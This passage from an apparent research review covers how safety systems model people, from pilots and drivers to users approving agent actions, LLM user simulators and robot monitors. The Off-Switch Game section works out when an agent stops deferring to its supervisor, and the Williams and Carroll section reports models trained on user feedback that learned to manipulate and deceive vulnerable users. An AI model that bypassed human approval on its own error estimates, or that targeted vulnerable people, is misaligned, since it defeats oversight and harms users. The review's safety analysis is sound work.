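| Straight | About 0 | 0 | 48 | 22 |
| With turns | 21 | 0.5 | 106 | 103 |
| With changes in climb or descent | 18 | 16 | 213 | 153 |
| With both | 39 | 34 | 333 | 398 |

In the most complicated encounters, one unresponsive pilot made a near-collision about 8 to 12 times as likely. Switching from TCAS to ACAS Xa reduced the risk by only 13% when both pilots responded, and increased it when one did not. The effect of an unresponsive pilot is much clearer than the difference between the two systems. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is better, because the encounters did not represent real traffic and the version tested was not the latest.

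The risk also depends on whether pilots who ignore the first advisory follow a later one. Stroeve simulated pilots who each had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. When those who ignored it also ignored every later one, between 1.0% and 2.1% of encounters ended in a near-collision. The figure can't fall below 1%, because both pilots ignore the system in 10% × 10% of encounters, and then no advisory can help. When those who ignored the first advisory usually complied with a later one, the range was 0.1% to 0.9%. European radar data suggests that pilots comply better with later advisories, but there is less evidence about later advisories than about first ones.

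One remedy is to have the aircraft fly the advisory automatically, without depending on the pilot's response. Some Airbus aircraft can do this, and SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* evaluates the approach for European airspace. Elsewhere, airlines mostly rely on training and safety campaigns.

Pilots' responses may become more important as regulators consider issuing advisories closer to the ground. In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) describe sessions in which NASA asked 12 pilots about lowering the altitude cut-off for ACAS Xa advisories from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. In the survey Stroeve cites, being too close to the ground accounted for 11% of the reasons for not following an advisory.

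### Drivers who have to step in

A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" at least knows that action is needed. Many partly automated cars steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to watch the road and intervene when necessary, sometimes without a warning. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash had the same job.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 meters. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or doing another task that required looking away. Conditions that made drivers slower on average also made their response times more variable, so a safety margin based on the average is least reliable when drivers are distracted.

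As with pilots, we can learn little from response times about people who don't respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. They apparently expected the car to avoid it, and a camera that checks where drivers are looking would have rated them as attentive.

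Attention can also decline as drivers get used to the system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied 20 volunteers who drove partly automated cars. After a month with a system that kept the car centered in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The sample is small, but the result suggests that tests with new users will overestimate how well experienced users supervise the system.

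### People who approve an agent's actions

Software agents raise the same problem when they ask a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching and intervening, so approving fewer actions does not by itself mean that they supervise less.

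None of these figures measures how often users read a request before approving it. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the approval rates of a user who catches every harmful request and a user who catches none differ by only 0.1 percentage points. A better test would insert harmful requests in a safe environment and count how many users refuse them.

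People may pay more attention to permission requests when they receive fewer of them. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that restricting its agent to part of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't measure whether people reviewed the remaining requests more carefully.

### When does an agent have a reason to defer?

An agent that plans with a model of its supervisor may conclude that asking the supervisor isn't worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure whether the action is good. If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options,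 because they allow the good actions and stop the bad ones.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

Now suppose the robot expects the person to make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

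0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

| Expected chance of a wrong decision | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 4 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4.0 | 4 | Either |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 | Act |

The robot's reason to defer disappears once it expects the person to be wrong more than a third of the time. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a fixed error rate keeps the arithmetic simple.)

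The value of deferring also depends on which kind of error the person makes. If the person wrongly approves bad actions but never blocks good ones, deferring is always worth at least 4. At worst, the person approves everything, which gives the same result as acting immediately. The robot then gains nothing by asking, and even a small penalty for the delay would lead it to act without asking. Without that penalty, deferring can be worse than acting immediately only if the person sometimes blocks good actions.

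The calculation uses the robot's estimate of the person's error rate, which may be wrong. If the estimate is 40% and the true rate is 10%, the robot acts instead of deferring and gets an average of 4, when deferring would have averaged 6.8. The person also loses the chance to stop the one action in five that does harm.

The more confident an agent is that its action is good, the lower the human error rate at which it stops deferring. If the chance that the action is good rises from 80% to 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the human error rate, so the agent stops deferring when it expects e to exceed about 9.5%. Designers who want such an agent to keep deferring can't rely on its expected-value calculation.

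## How well do language models predict what people will do?

An agent deciding whether to ask its supervisor needs to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong. If the agent runs on a language model, that estimate usually comes from the model, which learned about people mostly from text they wrote. If the model mispredicts the person the agent is working with, the agent can do the wrong thing. Developers also use language models to simulate users when training and testing agents, much as networks trained on recordings stood in for people in the cooking game. A model that simulates users badly can lead developers to approve an agent that fails with real people.

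### Choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had five models predict how people would answer questions such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers used 9,831 questions from a public dataset called choices13k, each answered by at least 15 people. The models made some predictions straight away and others after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers compared these predictions with what people chose and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff.

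People's choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94, but with people's choices at only 0.61. Such a model would probably be wrong about what most people take in the earlier choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys, rather than people, would choose.

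A human reviewer may not notice when a model predicts overly rational behavior. In a second experiment, people and models inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are.

These models date from 2024, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer reasoning models still maximize expected gains by default. That study tested the models' own choices rather than their predictions of other people. The result matters for developers who use a model to simulate a user, because the model makes the simulated user's choices.

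### A model tuned on psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model more human by training it on human choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written as text. The collection contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialized models psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new kinds of task.

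In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing expert ratings. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, Centaur scored 72.5 and the researchers' best simple rule scored 181.7. The researchers then used the choices that only Centaur had predicted to write a better rule, which scored 71.7. So Centaur's predictions reflected a pattern the researchers had missed, but a short formula could express it.

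The main published criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. A model that just repeats the player's last choice predicts most of the player's choices correctly, but if it played the game itself, it would never adapt to the swap.

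Centaur had some of the same problems. It predicted a simulated learner's choices well when given that learner's history. When given only its own earlier choices, it adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Untuned Llama predicted less well but switched more like the learner. Centaur also didn't reproduce a pattern from another task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Predicting the next choice well is therefore not enough for a planner that looks several steps ahead.

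Other critics question whether Centaur understands the tasks. In one test, researchers replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the option labeled J. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that the research suggests the model was mainly good at memorizing patterns. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

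### Tests of newer models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Centaur. The table shows the best result on each of five tasks.

| What the model had to predict | What it knew about the person | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| An answer on a personality questionnaire | Demographics, such as age and gender | 32.4% correct |
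| An answer on the questionnaire | Earlier answers | 43.1% correct |
| An answer on the questionnaire | All the other answers | 49.0% correct |
| The next move in an economic game | Earlier moves in that game | Off by 17.7 on a 100-point scale |
| The first move in an economic game | Moves in other games | Off by 24.8 on a 100-point scale |

Each question in the questionnaire had five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect predictor would score below 100%.

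The models also predicted too little variation among people. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in people's behavior. Underestimating variation can be more dangerous than making a moderate error about one person. Suppose behavior follows a normal distribution, and a model gets the average right but reproduces only 60% of the standard deviation. An extreme action that about 1 person in 44 takes would then have a predicted frequency of 1 in 2,300. A planner using that model would accept risks it should refuse, like the self-driving car in the yielding example. Centaur reproduced 93% of the standard deviation but ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals.

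Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Given some of a person's answers or writing, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly predicted between 39.3% and 41.8% of the withheld answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller open model, predicted 38.2% correctly, and 50.4% after the researchers tuned it on records of human behavior. The tuned model led the best rival by about 10 percentage points on the kinds of data it had trained on, but by only 2 points on four new questionnaires.

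The researchers also had the models play the participants in social science experiments. They measured each experiment's effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a scale on which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The frontier models' estimates were off by 1.25 to 3.9 on average, and the tuned model's by 0.22. If the simulated participants vary too little, the calculated effect is too large even when the difference between the groups is right. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not consistently match their size.

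More capable models don't reliably predict people better. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano simulated people's security behavior better than the larger GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning in GPT-5 did not help. The paper suggests that larger models may give idealized answers. If so, an agent that relies on people to refuse dangerous requests could overestimate how often they will refuse.

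Language models also don't change their play during a game the way people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes them as level-k players whose level depends on model size. In a game where players pay into a shared pot, people contributed less as the rounds went on, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

People may behave differently when they know they are dealing with a language model. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, includes an experiment with the beauty contest, a game in which players try to pick a number close to a fraction of the group's average. People picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model that accurately predicts how people treat one another could therefore be wrong about how they will treat an agent.

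### When the user has to act

Some jobs require the person an agent is helping to act as well as talk. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer, who only talks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a phone company whose customers also have to carry out steps. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The researchers combined simple faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. An agent solves a task if the phone works at the end.

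GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working with a customer, the researchers also let the agent operate the phone itself. When the agent had to guide a customer instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini.

That drop probably overstates the difficulty of guiding someone. When the agent worked alone, it also received a summary of the problem, which it otherwise had to get from the customer. In 3 of the 50 phone conversations the researchers checked, the simulated customer made a mistake that left the task impossible to complete. The models are from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

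Giving the simulated customer a limited set of actions made it more reliable. It made errors in 16% of the conversations about phone problems, compared with 40% of those with the shop and 47% of those with the airline. Real customers are less constrained, since they can misread a screen or say they have restarted a phone when they haven't. Agents did better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a simulated retired librarian who was easily flustered. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, which is much of what makes technical support hard.

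### Simulated users and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, and it scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

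The simulated customers were too easy to help. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and go along with the agent's mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent scored lower with four models tuned to simulate users or human-like behavior than it did with people, but the researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

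Simulated users also gave misleading ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic scoring didn't match people's judgment either. People said that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. A developer who trains an agent on either the simulated ratings or the automatic scores may reward it for things users don't value.

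When the researchers rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They grouped tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and chose three tasks from each level. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

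Part of the first gap is probably chance, because a task that an agent fails five times in a row is often not quite impossible. Even so, the results show that an average can hide large errors. The average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45% with American participants, but the typical gap at a given level of difficulty was 15 points. The averages differed by only 5 points because overestimates and underestimates partly canceled out.

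The simulator also matched some groups of people less closely than others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and real results was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. An agent tested only with simulated users could therefore fail some groups much more often than its developers expect.

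In both studies, people played customers by following written instructions, so the participants weren't real customers either. Someone who has really lost a booking may be less patient than a paid volunteer. If so, the simulators differ from real customers even more than they differed from the participants.

### Does a better model of people make manipulation easier?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that safety researchers should also look for ways to build advanced AI without human behavior models. A system that has learned little about people would have to learn much more before it could manipulate them. It is also easier to check. The paper's example is an AI that designs a city's transit system and produces a plan that people like. People's approval is good evidence that the plan is sound if the AI has no information about them, but if it has a detailed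 model of what they approve of, the plan may only be good at winning approval.

An agent that maximizes approval can choose what to tell people by predicting how they will respond, much as the leader-follower planner chose its maneuvers.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 with every user, while a manipulative answer scores 1 with the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it and −1 with everyone else. An agent that can't tell users apart would average −0.96 by manipulating everyone, so it stays honest. An agent that recognizes vulnerable users perfectly manipulates only them and averages 0.51. If recognition is imperfect, manipulation has the higher expected score whenever the agent is more than 75% sure that a user is vulnerable. Even perfect recognition raises the average score by only 0.01 over honesty with everyone, so developers watching the average would hardly notice the manipulation.

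Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. A random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Further safety training and using another model to filter out harmful answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

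The researchers decided what made the simulated users vulnerable, and vulnerability may be harder to detect in real people. In newer work, Ye and colleagues estimated traits such as anxiety and depression from people's writing and compared the estimates with people's own reports. The average correlation was 0.32 to 0.35 for the general-purpose models and 0.39 for their tuned model. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 26% of the people in the top tenth by estimate are also in the top tenth by self-report, compared with 10% of people picked at random. This is well below the 75% needed in the example. The required share would be lower if other users ignored the manipulation instead of punishing it, and an agent can learn more about a user as a conversation goes on.

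Knowing too little about people also causes problems, as Uber's crash in Tempe and the cafeteria robot that ignored cooperation both showed. Human oversight makes it hard to keep an AI ignorant of people, because an AI that learns from people's corrections also learns about them. Giving up that oversight could make the AI less safe overall. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult and propose developing alternatives while work on human models continues.

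The proposal to leave out human behavior models suits a system with a narrow technical job better than an agent that talks to people or moves among them. A language model has already learned a great deal about people from its training text. Leaving out a separate human behavior model also would not have prevented the manipulation in Williams and Carroll's experiment, because the models learned whom to target from the feedback. Changing what the training rewards is probably more useful for agents that deal with people. A car that predicts pedestrians to avoid hitting them, for example, gains nothing from their approval, however well it predicts them.

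## Can a planner notice that its model of a person is failing?

A planner can check its human behavior model by comparing each prediction with what the person does next. If a pedestrian keeps making moves that the model rated unlikely, the planner can rely less on the model and leave more room. The check has to detect a failing model before a collision becomes unavoidable, without raising so many false alarms that the robot hardly moves.

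### Treating beta as confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues built such a check into the quadcopter that shared a room with a person walking. In the Boltzmann model, beta usually describes how reliably a person picks the better actions. Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the model explains a person's current behavior. If someone steps around a coffee spill that the drone has no information about, the model explains the detour poorly, even though the detour is sensible. The drone can lower beta without identifying the reason for the detour, and this spreads its predictions over more of the room.

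The drone repeats these steps:

1. It observes the person's latest move.
2. For each of about ten possible values of beta, it calculates how probable the model made that move.
3. It updates its belief in each value by Bayes' rule: new belief in beta ∝ P(observed move | beta) × old belief in beta.
4. It shifts all the beliefs slightly toward equality, so that older evidence fades.
5. It predicts where the person will be using each value of beta, and averages the predictions according to its beliefs.
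6. It searches for an efficient route on which the estimated chance of a collision stays at or below 1%.

Suppose a person has three actions with modeled values of 0, −1 and −2, and the planner considers beta equally likely to be 0 or 3. The person then takes the worst action. That action has a probability of 33.3% if beta is 0 but only 0.24% if beta is 3, so the planner's belief that beta is 0 rises from 50% to 99.3%.

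| Action | Predicted if beta is 3 | Predicted if beta is 0 | Average before the update | Average after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (0) | 95.0% | 33.3% | 64.2% | 33.8% |
| Middle (−1) | 4.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 33.1% |
| Worst (−2) | 0.2% | 33.3% | 16.8% | 33.1% |

One surprising move doubles the predicted chance of the worst action, from 17% to 33%. Confidence recovers more slowly. Without fading, the person would have to take the best action five times in a row before the probability that beta is 0 fell below 50% again.

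Fading also limits the planner's confidence in its model. Without fading, a person who had taken the best action 20 times would have to take the worst action five times in a row before the planner assigned a higher probability to a beta of 0 than to a beta of 3. If each step instead moved the probabilities 5% of the way back to equal odds, the probability of a beta of 0 could never fall below 2.5%, and a single worst action would raise it to at least 78%.

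### The drone experiments

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive method with two methods that kept confidence in the model constant, either high (a beta of 10) or very low (a beta of 0.05).

When the drone's model included the walker's destination and the floor was clear, the three methods did about equally well. When people walked around the unseen spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to the person. When people walked to two known destinations and then to one missing from the model, all three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

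A planner that always assigns low confidence to its model, keeping beta near zero, isn't necessarily the safest. The model then predicts something like aimless wandering, which may underestimate how far a person walks in one direction.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes the same approach with several people and robots. In a demonstration, two people stepped around each other in a way the model did not cover. The predictions spread out, and one of the drones waited until a person had passed.

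The method assumes that people don't react to the drone, and the replayed walkers couldn't react. This assumption is cautious if people tend to step aside, but not if they step into the drone's path. The method also uses a single number, beta, to represent every kind of error. A low beta doesn't show whether the person is avoiding a spill, heading somewhere else or looking at a phone, although each would call for a different prediction.

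The 1% limit can also allow routes with a total collision risk above 1%. To save time, the planner uses the highest chance of a collision at any single moment as its estimate for the whole route. A route with a 0.9% chance at each of three moments could have a total risk of up to 2.7% and still pass. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, but argue that frequent replanning makes up for it because the drone can change course as the predicted risk rises.

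### Guarding against a wrong belief

Spreading the predictions doesn't make them cover everything a person might do. With beta at 0 in the three-action example, the predicted chance of someone taking the worst action ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. But someone walking steadily toward a place missing from the model may take that action every time. A planner with a 1% limit could then ignore the spot where the person will be.

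*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a wheeled robot whose model of a person includes two possible destinations. The person walks straight between them. A planner using ordinary Bayesian predictions gives this middle route too little probability, and in simulation the robot collides with the person.

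Their own method uses probabilities only to separate likely moves from unlikely ones. It starts from the person's position and the robot's current belief about where the person is going. It considers every move whose probability under that belief is above a threshold, and treats these moves alike. Each move changes the person's position and, once the robot observes it, the robot's belief. The new belief determines which moves are likely enough at the next step. Repeating this gives every combination of position and belief that could arise, and the robot avoids all of those positions.

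Walking straight ahead is fairly likely whichever destination the person has, so the prediction still includes the middle route. The robot passed safely in simulation, and the researchers demonstrated the method on a real robot with a person.

The method can tolerate a wrong starting belief, as long as every move the person is likely to make also passes the threshold under that belief. The prediction then includes every position the person can reach by such moves. A person who makes a move below the threshold can still surprise the robot. A lower threshold guards against more surprises but leaves the robot less space to move. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that guarded against every possible move had to leave the area.

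The calculation also becomes harder as the model includes more possibilities. With two destinations, the computer has to track the person's two coordinates and one probability. Each additional destination adds another probability, and the computation required tends to grow exponentially with the number of quantities tracked.

### How late does the warning come?

A monitor can react only after the person does something that doesn't fit the model. In the yielding example, a driver who will yield and one who won't may behave identically until the first has to brake, so a monitor may not be able to distinguish them by speed before then. If both approach at 15 meters per second and the yielding driver brakes at 3 meters per second squared, that driver can wait until 37.5 meters from the junction, 2.5 seconds away at that speed, to start braking.

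Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly a robot could lose confidence in its model of a person. They treated the person's moves as controlling the robot's belief, and searched for the moves that would change it fastest. In their example, the robot models a person in a bookstore as walking to the door at 0.6 meters per second. It observes the person about every 0.45 seconds and initially gives a beta of 0 and a beta of 1 equal probability.

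Even with the most revealing moves, the robot needed 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that the model did not explain the person's behavior. The person could walk about 0.5 to 1.6 meters in that time. Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where the person could walk away from the door. It was slower in a cramped corner, where every available move could also have been the start of a route to the door. Detection also took longer when the robot began with more trust in its model.

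These are best-case times, and real people don't try to make their intentions obvious. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious around people in confined spaces, where errors take longer to show.

Regaining confidence can take even longer. Bansal and colleagues analyzed a robot that starts out 90% sure a person is moving at random, when the person is actually walking roughly straight. The robot needs 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth, depending on how closely the person keeps to a straight line.

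These times matter for contingent plans, which keep several options open until the robot knows more. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming car might go straight or turn. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout. The others committed to one possibility, either after 0.33 seconds or after the calculated maximum time needed to identify the other driver's goal.

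| Planner | Initial belief about the other driver | Average smallest gap between the cars | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both | – | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Commits after 0.33 seconds | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| | Equal odds | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Commits after the calculated time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| | Equal odds | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
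| | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

A negative gap means the cars overlapped. Committing too early caused collisions unless the car had guessed correctly from the start. Waiting for the calculated time kept the average gap above half a meter and got the car closer to its goal than guarding against both possibilities did. But the gaps varied widely between runs, so a positive average doesn't mean every run was safe. The calculation also relies on the driver doing one of the two things in the model.

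### Distinguishing cooperation from model failure

If a planner's model assumes that people ignore the robot, its monitor can wrongly flag cooperation as model failure. When a driver slows down to let a self-driving car merge, the slowdown doesn't fit the model, so confidence in the model falls and the car becomes more cautious just when it has room to merge.

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) extend the model to include the driver's reaction. Their method jointly estimates whether the other driver is leading or following in a leader-follower game and how well that game explains the driver's behavior. The second estimate uses beta, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

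Confidence in the model controls a safety monitor that can override the car's planner. A standard worst-case monitor takes over when the car is about to enter a situation where the other driver could force a collision, however well the car responds. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores any acceleration or steering by the other driver that the model rates as very unlikely. As confidence in the model falls, the monitor ignores fewer actions, until it guards against almost everything the other driver could physically do.

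The researchers simulated 20 encounters for each combination of monitor, driver and road. The table gives the override rate, which measures how much of the time the monitor was in control. There were no collisions.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modeled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
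| Behaves as modeled, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive monitor intervened much less often than the worst-case monitor with drivers who fitted the model, and about as often with the distracted driver. Both estimates were necessary. When the researchers removed beta, so that the monitor always relied on the game, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. When they kept beta but used a model in which people ignore the car, the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, about the same as the worst-case monitor's.

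Twenty encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The distracted driver also kept the same speed and steering, which should be fairly easy to detect. A driver who begins to give way and then speeds up would be a harder test, because the monitor would already have become less cautious.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. Their monitor flagged fewer of these encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some that the drivers had handled on their own.

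### Has the person noticed the danger?

A planner can respond better if it can identify why someone isn't behaving as expected. In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021), a self-driving car estimates whether a pedestrian is taking the danger into account. It estimates the danger awareness coefficient described earlier, which is 1 for a pedestrian who tries to keep away from the car and 0 for one who doesn't, and updates the estimate after each step the pedestrian takes.

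The car can also flash its high beams when the risk of a collision starts to limit its plans. The flash may alert a pedestrian who hasn't seen the car, and the pedestrian's response gives the car new evidence. In simulation, a pedestrian who hadn't noticed the car ran back to the sidewalk after the flash, and the car continued without stopping. A pedestrian who didn't care kept walking, so the car stopped.

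A coefficient of 0 can mean that the pedestrian hasn't seen the car, is careless or expects the car to stop. All three lead to the same predicted movement, but a warning is most likely to help in the first case. Even when aware of the car, the simulated pedestrian reacted late after badly misjudging its position, and ran forward across the road instead of back. A planner could easily misclassify such a person as unaware.

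In this simple test, the car and the pedestrian each moved along a straight line, and the car accepted a collision risk of up to 10% at each predicted step, far more than a real car should. No real pedestrian took part, so it remains unclear how people would interpret the flash, which some drivers use to mean "go ahead".

### Monitors for learned predictors

Many self-driving cars use neural networks to predict what other road users will do, and these networks have no beta to adjust. Their uncertainty estimates may not help, because a network can still assign high confidence to its predictions when conditions differ from its training data. Recent monitors therefore look for other signs of failure.

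A planner can track its prediction network's errors. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that these errors switch between a low and a high level even in ordinary traffic. Between 6% and 42% of errors were at the high level, depending on the dataset and the network. An alarm sensitive enough for a quiet highway would therefore go off too often in a busy city center.

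Their monitor first estimates which level the latest error belongs to, and then updates a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + log(P(error | predictor failing) / P(error | predictor working normally)))

An error twice as likely under failure as under normal operation adds 0.69 to the score. If the alarm threshold were 3, five such errors in a row would set off the alarm, but one would not. The actual threshold depends on the current error level.

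In simulated error sequences where each level tended to persist, this monitor took an average of 11.2 steps to detect a failure, compared with 18.7 for a monitor that ignored the levels. False alarms occurred about once every 2,200 steps. At ten steps per second, this monitor would take 1.1 seconds to detect a failure, and false alarms would occur about every four minutes. In another test, the delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when the monitor had no information about what errors to expect after a failure.

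*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a monitor that uses pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect a change in how often the errors switch levels. The monitor reduced detection delays by 15% to 35% compared with the best earlier method of this type. Guo and Su created the failures by altering recorded paths by half a meter on average, which raised the prediction error by 148%. Small changes in movement can therefore badly mislead a predictor, but the test doesn't show how quickly the monitor would detect a real person doing something new.

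Monitors of this kind also have to wait for the outcome, so a car can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds later. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reduces this delay by testing the network on movement the car has already seen. An added part of the network predicts the second half of a road user's observed path from the first half. The monitor then measures how much training on the prediction error would change this added part. A large change suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. The method detected unfamiliar situations substantially better than earlier methods on two driving datasets, and it could give early warning of collisions in a highway simulator.

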